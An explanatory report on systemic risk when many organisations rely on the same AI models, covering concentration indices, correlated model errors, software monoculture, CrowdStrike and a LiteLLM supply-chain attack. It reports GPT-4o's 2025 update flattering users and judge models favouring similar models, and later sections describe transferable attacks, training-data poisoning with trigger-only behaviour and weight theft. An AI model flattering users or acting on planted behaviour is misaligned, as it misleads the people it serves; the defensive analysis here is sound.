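With the columns filled in, an analyst can calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, for each of them. With shares in percentages, a monopoly scores 10,000 instead of 1. Four providers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, in this case about 3.3.

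If the providers with 40% and 20% run on the same cloud, and the other two each have a cloud of their own, the cloud layer has shares of 60, 30 and 10. Its index is 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600, equivalent to about 2.2 equal suppliers. The increase of 1,600 is twice the product of the two combined shares. Counting models instead of providers can lower the index. If the largest provider's customers are split evenly between two of its models, the model layer has shares of 20, 20, 30, 20 and 10, and the index is 2,200. That is a fair measure only if the two models fail separately, and they may not, because models from one developer often share much of their training.

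The cloud figure also assumes that each provider uses one cloud. A provider is less exposed than 4,600 implies if it can move all its work to a second cloud immediately, and more exposed if it needs two clouds working at the same time.

Real data rarely allow such a simple calculation. Cen and colleagues obtained 0.054 for computing and hardware and 0.036 for models, or 540 and 360 on the percentage scale. These low values are based on each company's share of publicly reported business relationships, so a small pilot project can count as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would give higher concentration. The figure from Trout and colleagues is also hard to convert into an index value. Three providers with a combined share of 80% could give an index of about 2,100 if their shares are equal, or close to 6,400 if one of them has nearly all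 of it.

### Spending, users and critical use

Market shares based on spending, however accurate, are a poor guide to critical use. Among Ramp's customers, Kharazian reports, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the money that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. A provider's share of this spending therefore mostly reflects how well it sells to programmers. The average price of a million tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers measure use, also fell by 21% in a month, so an organisation can spend less on a model while relying on it more.

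A provider with 5% of national AI spending adds 25 points to the national index, but if it supplies the patient-sorting tool in 30 of the region's 100 hospitals, its failure can overload the region. Its share of spending can be small because sorting patients takes a few short requests per person, which cost very little compared with writing software all day. Counting users would not help either, since an ambulance control room may have six people on shift, while thousands of office workers use the same model to tidy their emails.

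Total usage can also hide organisations that depend on a model. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use is steady during the working week and falls sharply at weekends, and concluded that people still direct most of it. That may be true of the total, but a few heavy spenders account for most of that total, so a helpline that uses a model to answer calls all weekend would not show up in it.

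Vendors' figures can still show what an official survey should ask about next. In Kharazian's data, customer service and support rose from 0.8% of classified spending in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. The data don't show whether companies have also laid off their telephone staff, but it would be worth asking them.

Questions about the task distinguish dependence from trial use. What would stop if the tool were unavailable tomorrow? How soon would someone come to harm? When did staff last do the work without it, and are those people still there? An organisation that can't name anything that would stop is only trying the tool out, however much it spends, and can be left off the map for now.

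Starting with critical tasks also takes less work than starting with models. Listing every user of a popular model is impractical, but a region's 100 hospitals can each report how they sort patients, and a handful of vendors can name the models and cloud services their products run on. The health ministry can then count how many hospitals depend on each one and compare the largest group with the number the region can manage without.

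## Estimating how often models fail together

A map of who uses which model shows which organisations could fail together, but not how often. Reliability engineers have long estimated rates of joint failure for pumps, valves and generators that back one another up. Their simplest method, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures come from causes that disable every unit at once, such as a flood in the room they share. It treats the rest as independent.

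Suppose that three units each fail 1% of the times they are needed. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or one time in a million. If β is 0.1, a shared cause disables all three 0.1 × 0.01 of the time, or one time in a thousand, and independent failures of all three add less than one in a million (0.009³). Joint failure is therefore about a thousand times more likely, even though nine in ten of each unit's failures are still independent.

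If the units failed independently, adding a fourth would cut the joint failure rate to one in 100 million. With β at 0.1, the rate would stay at about one in a thousand however many units the engineers added, but halving β would halve the rate.

In the region whose 100 hospitals each have a separate tool, the chance of an overload on a given day is about 10⁻²¹ if the tools fail independently. If one tool failure in ten came from a cause common to all the tools, every hospital would be impaired on one day in a thousand, or about once in three years.

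The model is crude because real shared causes often disable only some units. Estimating β also requires records of past joint failures, which are scarce for a new technology. The best early evidence on whether separate development makes failures independent comes from ordinary software.

### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from the same specification, and the computer acts on the majority's answer. The idea dates from 1978, but the cost of writing several versions mostly limited it to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply.

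The method is very promising if separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decided from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

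Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. Shared teaching does not obviously explain the common faults either, since they involved programs from both universities.

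Writing separate versions still helped. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three of the programs, chosen at random, would have failed on about 37, counting a vote as lost whenever at least two of the three err. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the same numbers would hold elsewhere.

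Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why people who never speak to one another can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all programmers who would get input *x* wrong. Two programmers working separately will then both get it wrong with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is

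*p*² + the variance of *θ*,

where *p* is the average failure rate of one program. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so that is the only case in which the programs fail independently.

For example, suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, meaning that half of all programmers would fail on each of them, and that nobody would fail on the rest. One program fails 1% of the time, as before, but two fail together on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of inputs, which is fifty times the independent rate. If conditions change so that 20% of inputs are hard, the joint failure rate rises tenfold even though neither program has changed. Similarly, a hospital tool that misjudges a rare illness will normally do so for a few patients, scattered over many days and places, but in an outbreak of that illness it will misjudge many patients in the same week.

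Testing can reveal frequent joint failures, as it did for Knight and Leveson, but it cannot show that very rare ones are absent. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion uses would take billions of test cases.

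### Identical copies and shared updates

Organisations that run copies of one model get no protection from separate development. The copies can give different answers, because most chat products choose words partly at random and each customer adds its own instructions. But they all have the same defects in their weights, so β is close to 1 for failures caused by those defects.

A provider's update is the clearest case, since it can put a new defect into every copy at once. The best documented example is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began sending the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was flattering people, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. They changed its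 standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

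Before releasing the update, OpenAI had tested it on standard sets of questions, asked experts to try it, and given it to a small number of users while others kept the old version. The test scores were good. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

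In a staged release, a provider gives an update to a small share of users and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. This works well for failures that are frequent and obvious. The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed computers immediately, so a first stage of a few thousand machines would probably have revealed the fault before it reached millions.

A small rollout stage can miss rare faults. If a defect affects one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no examples. Tripling the trial reduces that to 5%, but someone still has to recognise the example as a fault. Sycophancy was not rare, and a larger trial with the same measurements would have misled OpenAI in the same way, since users enjoyed the flattery. A flood model that is slightly too optimistic would also pass, because no stage lasts long enough for the floods to happen.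 Staging an update also doesn't catch defects that were already in the old version.

The composition of the first stage matters as well as its size. Our region can cope with 20 impaired hospitals, so an update that goes to ten hospitals first cannot cause an overload, however badly it fails. But a provider that chooses 5% of its customers at random may include a software vendor whose tool runs in 30 hospitals. To avoid this, the provider would need to know who depends on its customers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that organisations using groups of AI agents increase their exposure to possible harm step by step as they test.

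### Mistakes that rival models share

Competing companies train their models separately, much as the students wrote their programs separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the models' mistakes overlap, using more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards based on multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

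For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. On HELM, the pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

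The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and part of that agreement is chance. Removing the 33 points that random choice would produce and rescaling gives (60 − 33)/(100 − 33), or about 40%. The same correction gives about 34% for the Hugging Face data, so the two leaderboards agree better than the raw figures suggest. Neither the raw nor the corrected figures are correlations between the models' errors. Suppose two models each miss 10% of questions, independently, so that both miss 1%. If one wrong option is especially tempting, they might choose the same one on 60% of the questions they both miss, but the correlation between their errors would still be zero.

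Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 percentage points more often than two average ones. One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An analyst who finds a pair like this should ask the vendors whether one model was derived from the other.

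Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. It is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they in fact agreed on 90%, their similarity would be about 0.46. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, rather than only its final choice.

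They applied this to 130 models, sorted into five bands by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models' answers were only slightly more similar on hard questions than on easy ones, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Similarity between models matters for companies that use one model to check another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. After controlling for accuracy, they found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from a model in another family, although the latter was more accurate on multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

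Both studies rely largely on multiple-choice tests and on models that newer ones have surpassed. They also show that more accurate models tend to be more similar, but not why. Overlapping training data is one plausible cause, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) works out when it should matter. Its theory covers models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and that all learn from the same collection of examples.

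Some errors in such models come from randomness in the training procedure. Retraining on the same examples produces models that tend to make mistakes about different people, and under certain conditions the chance that every model fails the same person falls exponentially with the number of models. Other errors come from gaps in the data. If one person in a thousand belongs to an unusual group, a sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample is liable to misjudge them. Retraining on the same sample doesn't fix this, but a sample of 5,000 people would miss the group less than 1% of the time. Two rivals that buy the same patient records may therefore fail the same patients even if they build their models very differently.

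### When wrong test answers look like shared blind spots

The average agreement between pairs of models does not determine how often every available model would be wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined this for 67 current models from 21 providers. The June version reported that all 67 failed the same 17 of 330 hard mathematics questions (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs.

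The result was wrong. In September the project's web page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), reported an audit that traced all 17 failures to errors in the evaluation. Sixteen were graded incorrectly, often because the answer key contained an entry such as "864 inches²" that no reply could match, and in the other the answer had been cut off. The corrected count is zero out of 330. A similar claim, that all the models failed 10 of 79 science questions once the multiple-choice options were removed, also did not hold up when the researchers kept only questions that could be answered without the options. Across all the tests, there was still one question out of 124 that every model failed, and the project's raters judged it ambiguous.

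After the correction, the study contains no convincing example of a question that every model gets wrong. This is encouraging, but zero failures out of 330 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The questions also came from school subjects and programming contests rather than from settings such as emergency wards. And a sector normally relies on two or three models, which will fail together more often than all 67 will.

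Bad questions also affected earlier work. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models missed. On one question all 37 chose the same answer, and on six more 36 did, apparently because the questions were flawed. Such errors could account for some of the rise in similarity that Kim et al. and Goel et al. reported. Better models make fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of their recorded mistakes will be correct answers that disagree with a faulty answer key. Other good models will give the same correct answers. Measuring this effect would require checking the questions by hand.

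One mathematical point in the 67-model study still holds after the correction. For three or more models, knowing how each pair behaves is not enough to calculate how often all of them fail. For example, three models might each be wrong half the time, with any two erring independently of each other. If all three are fully independent, they are all wrong on one question in eight. If the number of wrong models is always even, with the four possible patterns (none wrong, or any two) equally likely, they are never all wrong. If the number is always odd, with its four patterns equally likely, they are all wrong on one question in four. Each pair behaves the same way in all three cases, so an analyst who needs the joint failure rate has to count joint failures directly.

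### A forecasting test

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models on real events instead of exam questions. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already settled. He defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro concluded that the three models were effectively "a single oracle with noise".

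A correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors is only weak evidence that they think alike, because the outcome is part of both errors and creates a correlation by itself. Suppose that two people type random numbers between 0 and 1 without reading the questions, and that half the events happen. Each person's error has a variance of 1/12 from the random numbers plus 1/4 from the outcomes, which makes 1/3. The 1/4 is common to both, so their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The comparison with humans is therefore useful only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way. It would be better to calculate the correlation separately for the events that happened and for those that did not, because the random typists' errors would then have a correlation of zero.

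Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' mistakes. He checked whether human forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 had moved towards what the models would later say. They had, but no more than he would expect from people learning about the events themselves. Because the sample was small, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as his estimate suggested. Metaculus users were also far more accurate than the models, which probably makes them less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

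### How many independent models a group is worth

When several models estimate the same quantity and someone averages their answers, a standard formula shows how much their shared errors cost. Let *n* models have errors of equal size, and let *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average error is the variance for one model multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. With independent models it would be 1/*n*. The group is therefore worth

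*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. With five models and a correlation of 0.6, that is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Correlation between errors | Two models | Five models | Ten models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The last column is 1/*ρ*, the largest number of independent models that a group of equally correlated models can be equivalent to, however large the group. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a comparable limit for combining language models' answers, beyond which adding correlated models stops reducing the error.

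The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured is not a correlation between errors, so it does not belong in this formula. The correlation of 0.6 in the table is an illustration. Nobody has established a general value for rival models, and the value will differ from task to task. The formula applies to averages and does not give the chance that every model fails at once, which depends on the rare cases that all of them get wrong.

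### When a second model still helps

A second model helps most against failures unrelated to what the models learned in training. If one provider has an outage or releases a bad update, a rival's model on separate infrastructure can be a good backup even if the two normally make exactly the same mistakes.

A second model works as a check against wrong answers. Suppose that two triage tools each misjudge 5% of patients and that the correlation between their errors is 0.4. Both are then wrong about 2.15% of patients. If they make the same mistake in 60% of those cases, they agree on a wrong answer for about 1.3% of patients. A reviewer who settled every disagreement correctly would reduce the share of misjudged patients from 5% to 1.3%. However, staff would have to look again at about 6.6% of patients, which may be difficult on the busiest days. Without a reviewer, the hospital would know only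 that at least one of the tools is wrong when they disagree.

Letting several models vote avoids the extra work but can reduce accuracy if some models are better than others. If one model is right 95% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and all three are independent, the majority is right only 89% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the best one. According to *CO · FAILURE*, the main obstacle to combining today's models is knowing which of them to trust on a given question.

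Similar models can agree on the same wrong answer. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian AI research organisation Gradient Institute, suggests treating unanimous answers to ambiguous or novel cases as a possible warning sign. It recommends adding checks of a different kind, such as human review or fixed rules. For example, a rule that no patient with chest pain waits more than ten minutes for a nurse does not depend on training data, so a provider changing its model will not make the rule wrong, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

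The most useful measurement for the health ministry would come from its own patients. It could run every tool in use on the same past cases, using records that show what was wrong with each patient, and count the cases that two or more tools got wrong. Doctors should then read those cases, because some of the apparent mistakes will turn out to be errors in the records. For the rest, the ministry should ask what could bring many such patients to its hospitals in the same week.

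## Shared security flaws and the software monoculture debate

When several models make the same mistake by accident, the cases that trigger it are usually scattered over many days, but an attacker who finds a shared flaw can trigger it everywhere on a single day of their choosing. Computer security researchers have argued since the early 2000s about whether this makes widely shared software dangerous, and much of their debate applies to AI models.

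### The case against one dominant system

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known case against software monoculture in *CyberInsecurity*. They criticised the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which had 94% of American sales of consumer operating software in 2002. Because nearly all computers had the same flaws, an attack program did not need to identify the type of machine it had reached. Spare computers with the same flaws were no defence, because the same attack would work on them.

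The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003 showed how fast an attack could spread through a shared flaw. Slammer, a program that copied itself from computer to computer without anyone's help, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It contained no destructive instructions, but its copies sent out enough traffic to overload networks. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and emergency call handlers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. Many network operators were blocking the traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

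Each copy of Slammer sent itself to about 4,000 random internet addresses a second in the early minutes. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion possible addresses, a copy found a new victim roughly every 14 seconds. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. If a similar rule had halved the number of machines vulnerable to Slammer, each copy would have taken about 29 seconds to find a victim. The worm would have reached half as many machines, but still too quickly for anyone to intervene. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour, so using an unpopular product was no longer much protection.

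Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw six months before Slammer appeared. Geer and colleagues explained why so many machines still lacked it. Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days, more than most users could keep up with. Ordinary users often did not know how to install patches, and the operators of critical systems feared that a patch would break something.

### The case for one well-defended system

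Uniformity also has benefits. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes two biologists who wrote in 2002 that the electronic monoculture that spreads infection also makes communication easier. Critics of Geer and colleagues argued that uniformity can also make computers safer.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, examined a US Air Force plan to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The report of their workshop, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separates attacks by the weakness they exploit:

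- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a computer. A monoculture reduces these, because experts can prepare one setup carefully and lock it.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, because every machine has the same errors.
- Trust attacks exploit one machine's willingness to believe another. Variety makes these worse, because an attacker can break into whichever kind of machine is weakest and use it to reach the others.

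The workshop's organisers recommended that the Air Force go ahead and add variety automatically. Windows Vista, for example, put parts of the operating system at random positions in memory, so an attack that relied on a fixed position would usually crash the program instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called this combination "a very sensible defense". Their argument assumed that configuration mistakes were the main weakness at the time, which the workshop's participants believed but had no data to confirm. An attack can also still crash the computer, which is a problem for an organisation that needs it to keep running.

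Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later qualified his own position in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of the more than a billion computers it might have reached. He also argued that variety is expensive, because an organisation with two operating systems needs experts in both, and that one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that less expert staff maintain. In his view, two or three products offer little variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato traditionally grown in South America, and each product in a network gives attackers another way in. Schneier still thought monoculture was dangerous, but considered it more important to protect the systems people already had.

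The arguments about cost and trust are about variety inside one organisation, whereas Geer and colleagues were worried about too little variety across a whole society, so both can be right. If one hospital runs a single product and the next runs a different one, each has only one system to secure, and no single flaw reaches them both. The smaller vendors would each have less money to spend on security, though, and hospitals that exchange records may still trust one another's machines.

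### A faulty update from a security company

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was an accident, but it tests both positions. CrowdStrike sells a program that watches computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The harm was out of proportion to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

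A 50% limit on any one operating system would not have addressed this failure, because the shared fault was in a product that few Windows machines used. But variety limited the harm, as Geer and colleagues would have expected. Mac and Linux computers kept working, and so did Windows machines that were offline during the 78 minutes or ran an older version of CrowdStrike's program.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had crashed, which technicians had to repair by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported that by 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of the company's Windows installations online was back to about 99% of its previous level. That count includes computers that never crashed, so the recovery rate among those that did may have been lower.

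CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent smaller updates about new kinds of attack to all customers at once to protect them quickly. A bug in its checking software let a faulty file through in one of these smaller updates. The company promised to stage them too and to give customers more control over when they arrive. Customers who delay these updates will also wait longer for protection against new attacks. Protecting everyone quickly is the main attraction of a single well-defended product, but sending the update to everyone at once also spread the damage.

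### A compromised library for connecting to AI models

LiteLLM is a free software library that connects applications to models from many AI companies. In March 2026, FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM to choose between providers on quality, speed and cost, discovered that someone had tampered with the library. LiteLLM makes its users less dependent on any one AI provider but leaves them all dependent on the same library.

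On 24 March, attackers published two versions of the library containing code that stole passwords and access keys. PyPI, the public index where most Python programmers get such libraries, blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads before then. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the bad versions were available for only about 40 minutes, which would imply nearly 3,000 downloads a minute. The library's average for all versions is about 1,700 a minute, so PyPI's longer time seems more plausible, unless downloads were unusually heavy that morning.

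Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, had confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor had a reason to present itself as one victim among many, so its statement is weak evidence of how many companies were affected.

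Many users had set their software to install one fixed version of LiteLLM, which limited the harm. PyPI estimated that only 40–50% of installations fetched the newest version. A bug in the malicious code also helped, because without it the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a code editor plug-in installed the library on one of the company's computers, where the bug crashed the machine. An engineer investigated, and FutureSearch was the first to report the problem to PyPI.

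LiteLLM's developers released a clean version on 30 March, but that could not recover the stolen keys. They told users to replace every password and key on any computer that had run the compromised versions. Attackers can also use stolen keys to compromise other products. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traced the campaign from Trivy, a security scanner compromised on 19 March, to LiteLLM and then, on 27 March, to a library from the communications company Telnyx. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, which the project used to check its own software. The variety of products did not stop the attackers, because they did not need all three to have the same flaw. The campaign resembles the trust attacks that worried Birman and Schneider.

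PyPI recommends that users wait a few days before installing new releases, except for security fixes. A three-day wait would have kept the bad versions of LiteLLM off users' machines, while Slammer succeeded because people waited more than six months to install the fix. The advice also depends on someone checking new releases during the wait. PyPI works with security researchers who do this, but if every ordinary user waited, there would be fewer chance discoveries like FutureSearch's.

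### Attacks that work on several models

Attacks on AI models usually exploit how a model responds to what it reads, rather than an error in code. An attack transfers if it was developed against one model and also works on another. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) found high rates of transfer, particularly to GPT-4, and warned that customers of commercial models may face attacks developed on open-weight ones. It also found that resistance varied widely. Llama-2, an open-weight model, withstood most kinds of attack, while the smaller Phi-2 was vulnerable to every kind tested. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates may be different now.

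Transfer can cancel much of the benefit of having several suppliers. In the region whose 100 hospitals can cope with 20 impaired at once, five equal suppliers nearly eliminated overloads when tools failed at random, because two suppliers rarely failed on the same day. But an attacker can wait until two flaws are available and use them together. Geer and colleagues noted that the Nimda worm could spread through any of five separate flaws.

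Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each year of finding a usable flaw in any one tool, and they save up the flaws they find to use on the same day. With five suppliers, two separate discoveries are enough to cause an overload, but one may be enough if flaws work across tools. In the last row, a flaw in one tool has a 30% chance of working on each of the others.

| How the hospitals get their tools | Chance per year that attackers can cause an overload | Average number of hospitals beyond capacity when they do |
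|---|---|---|
| One shared tool | 10% | 80 |
| Five equal suppliers, flaws never transfer | 8% | 22 |
| Five equal suppliers, flaws transfer 30% of the time | 33% | 37 |

Multiplying the two columns gives an expected 8 overloaded hospitals a year with the shared tool, about 2 with five suppliers and no transfer, and about 12 with five suppliers and transfer. With transfer, five suppliers are worse on average than one, although the worst days are usually less severe.

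These numbers are invented, and the comparison depends on the assumptions. A tool that all 100 hospitals use would probably attract more attackers than one that 20 use, and its vendor could afford better defences. Vendors may also repair a flaw before attackers find the next one, which would make the arrangement in the second row much safer. If the yearly chance of finding a flaw were 1% instead of 10%, and flaws did not transfer, using five suppliers instead of one would cut the chance of an overload from 1% to 0.1%. The health ministry could replace the 30% with a measurement by having its testers try every successful attack on all the tools in use.

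The automatic variety that Birman and Schneider recommended would not help much against these attacks. Moving a program in memory defeats attacks that depend on where its code or data is stored. Their workshop report acknowledged that this does not help when an attacker exploits what a system is designed to do. A language model is designed to respond to text, and a hostile message has the same effect wherever the weights are in memory.

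Schneier's point about surroundings does apply to AI agents. An attacker gains much less by misleading an agent that can only draft replies for a person to approve than by misleading one that pays invoices, even if both run the same model. Organisations can therefore reduce the harm from a shared flaw by limiting what each agent can do, without changing models.

### Flaws that come with the weights

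Poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. If the behaviour appears only in response to particular inputs, the model can pass ordinary tests. Adapted copies may inherit the behaviour, like any other defect, so testers have to check each important copy separately.

Poisoned material can also reach models that share no weights with the original model. Falsehoods passed accidentally from Claude 3 to Claude 4 through training data, and an attacker might use the same route deliberately.

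If attackers steal a model's weights, the provider's service keeps running, but the attackers can practise attacks on their own copy, where the provider cannot see them, and use whatever works against the provider's customers. The provider cannot get the copy back. It can only change its own model or defences until the attackers' practice no longer helps them.

An attacker who altered the weights on the provider's own computers could affect every customer at once. A provider can guard against this by calculating a short digital fingerprint of the approved weights file and regularly checking that the file in use still matches it. LiteLLM's developers published fingerprints of the versions they had checked so that users could check their own copies. A matching fingerprint shows only that the file has not changed since its approval, so it cannot reveal poisoning during training, when the flaw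 would already be in the approved file.

### Who can repair a shared model

The provider of a hosted model can repair it for every customer without any of them having to act. If Microsoft had been able to do that for SQL Server in 2002, Slammer would have had few machines to infect. A provider can often block a new attack quickly by filtering the model's inputs or outputs. Removing the underlying weakness may require more training, which takes longer and can change how the model behaves on other tasks. Customers often stay on an older version to avoid such changes, so the provider has to repair every version it still offers.

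A bad repair also reaches everyone. Releasing repairs in stages limits this risk, but if attackers are already using a flaw, they have longer to exploit it. A provider therefore needs a slow route for ordinary updates and a fast one for emergencies. CrowdStrike had both, and its faulty update went through the fast one. Even a fast route can include a trial of a few minutes.

Nobody can do the same for weights that organisations have downloaded. If the clinics in the imaginary city learn of a flaw in their open-weight model, they have to find a corrected version, repeat any fine-tuning, test the result and install it. Small clinics may lack the skills, and larger ones may hesitate to change a model that their doctors have already checked. Geer and colleagues gave much the same reasons for the unpatched computers of 2003.

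Downloaded models have security advantages as well. A clinic can keep its copy off the internet, where most attackers cannot reach it, and a provider's faulty update cannot affect it. Outside researchers can also study published weights and report flaws, although attackers can study them too. Hosting a model helps most when users are slow to install fixes and least when the provider makes the mistakes.

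### Questions to ask about one flaw

An assessor who learns of a flaw in a model should estimate how many organisations it affects. The count should include organisations whose tools run the model or an adapted copy of it, and those whose tools run a different model that is vulnerable to the same attack. Filters and limited permissions will protect some of them, so testers need to try the flaw on the finished products. The assessor can then compare the number of exposed organisations with the sector's spare capacity.

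How fast the harm could spread depends on its cause. A worm spreads by itself, and a faulty update can reach millions of machines in little more than an hour. Attackers who have to approach each organisation separately will usually need longer, unless they automate the work or can plant hostile text in a source that many systems read. A planted behaviour might be in use for months before anyone recognises it.

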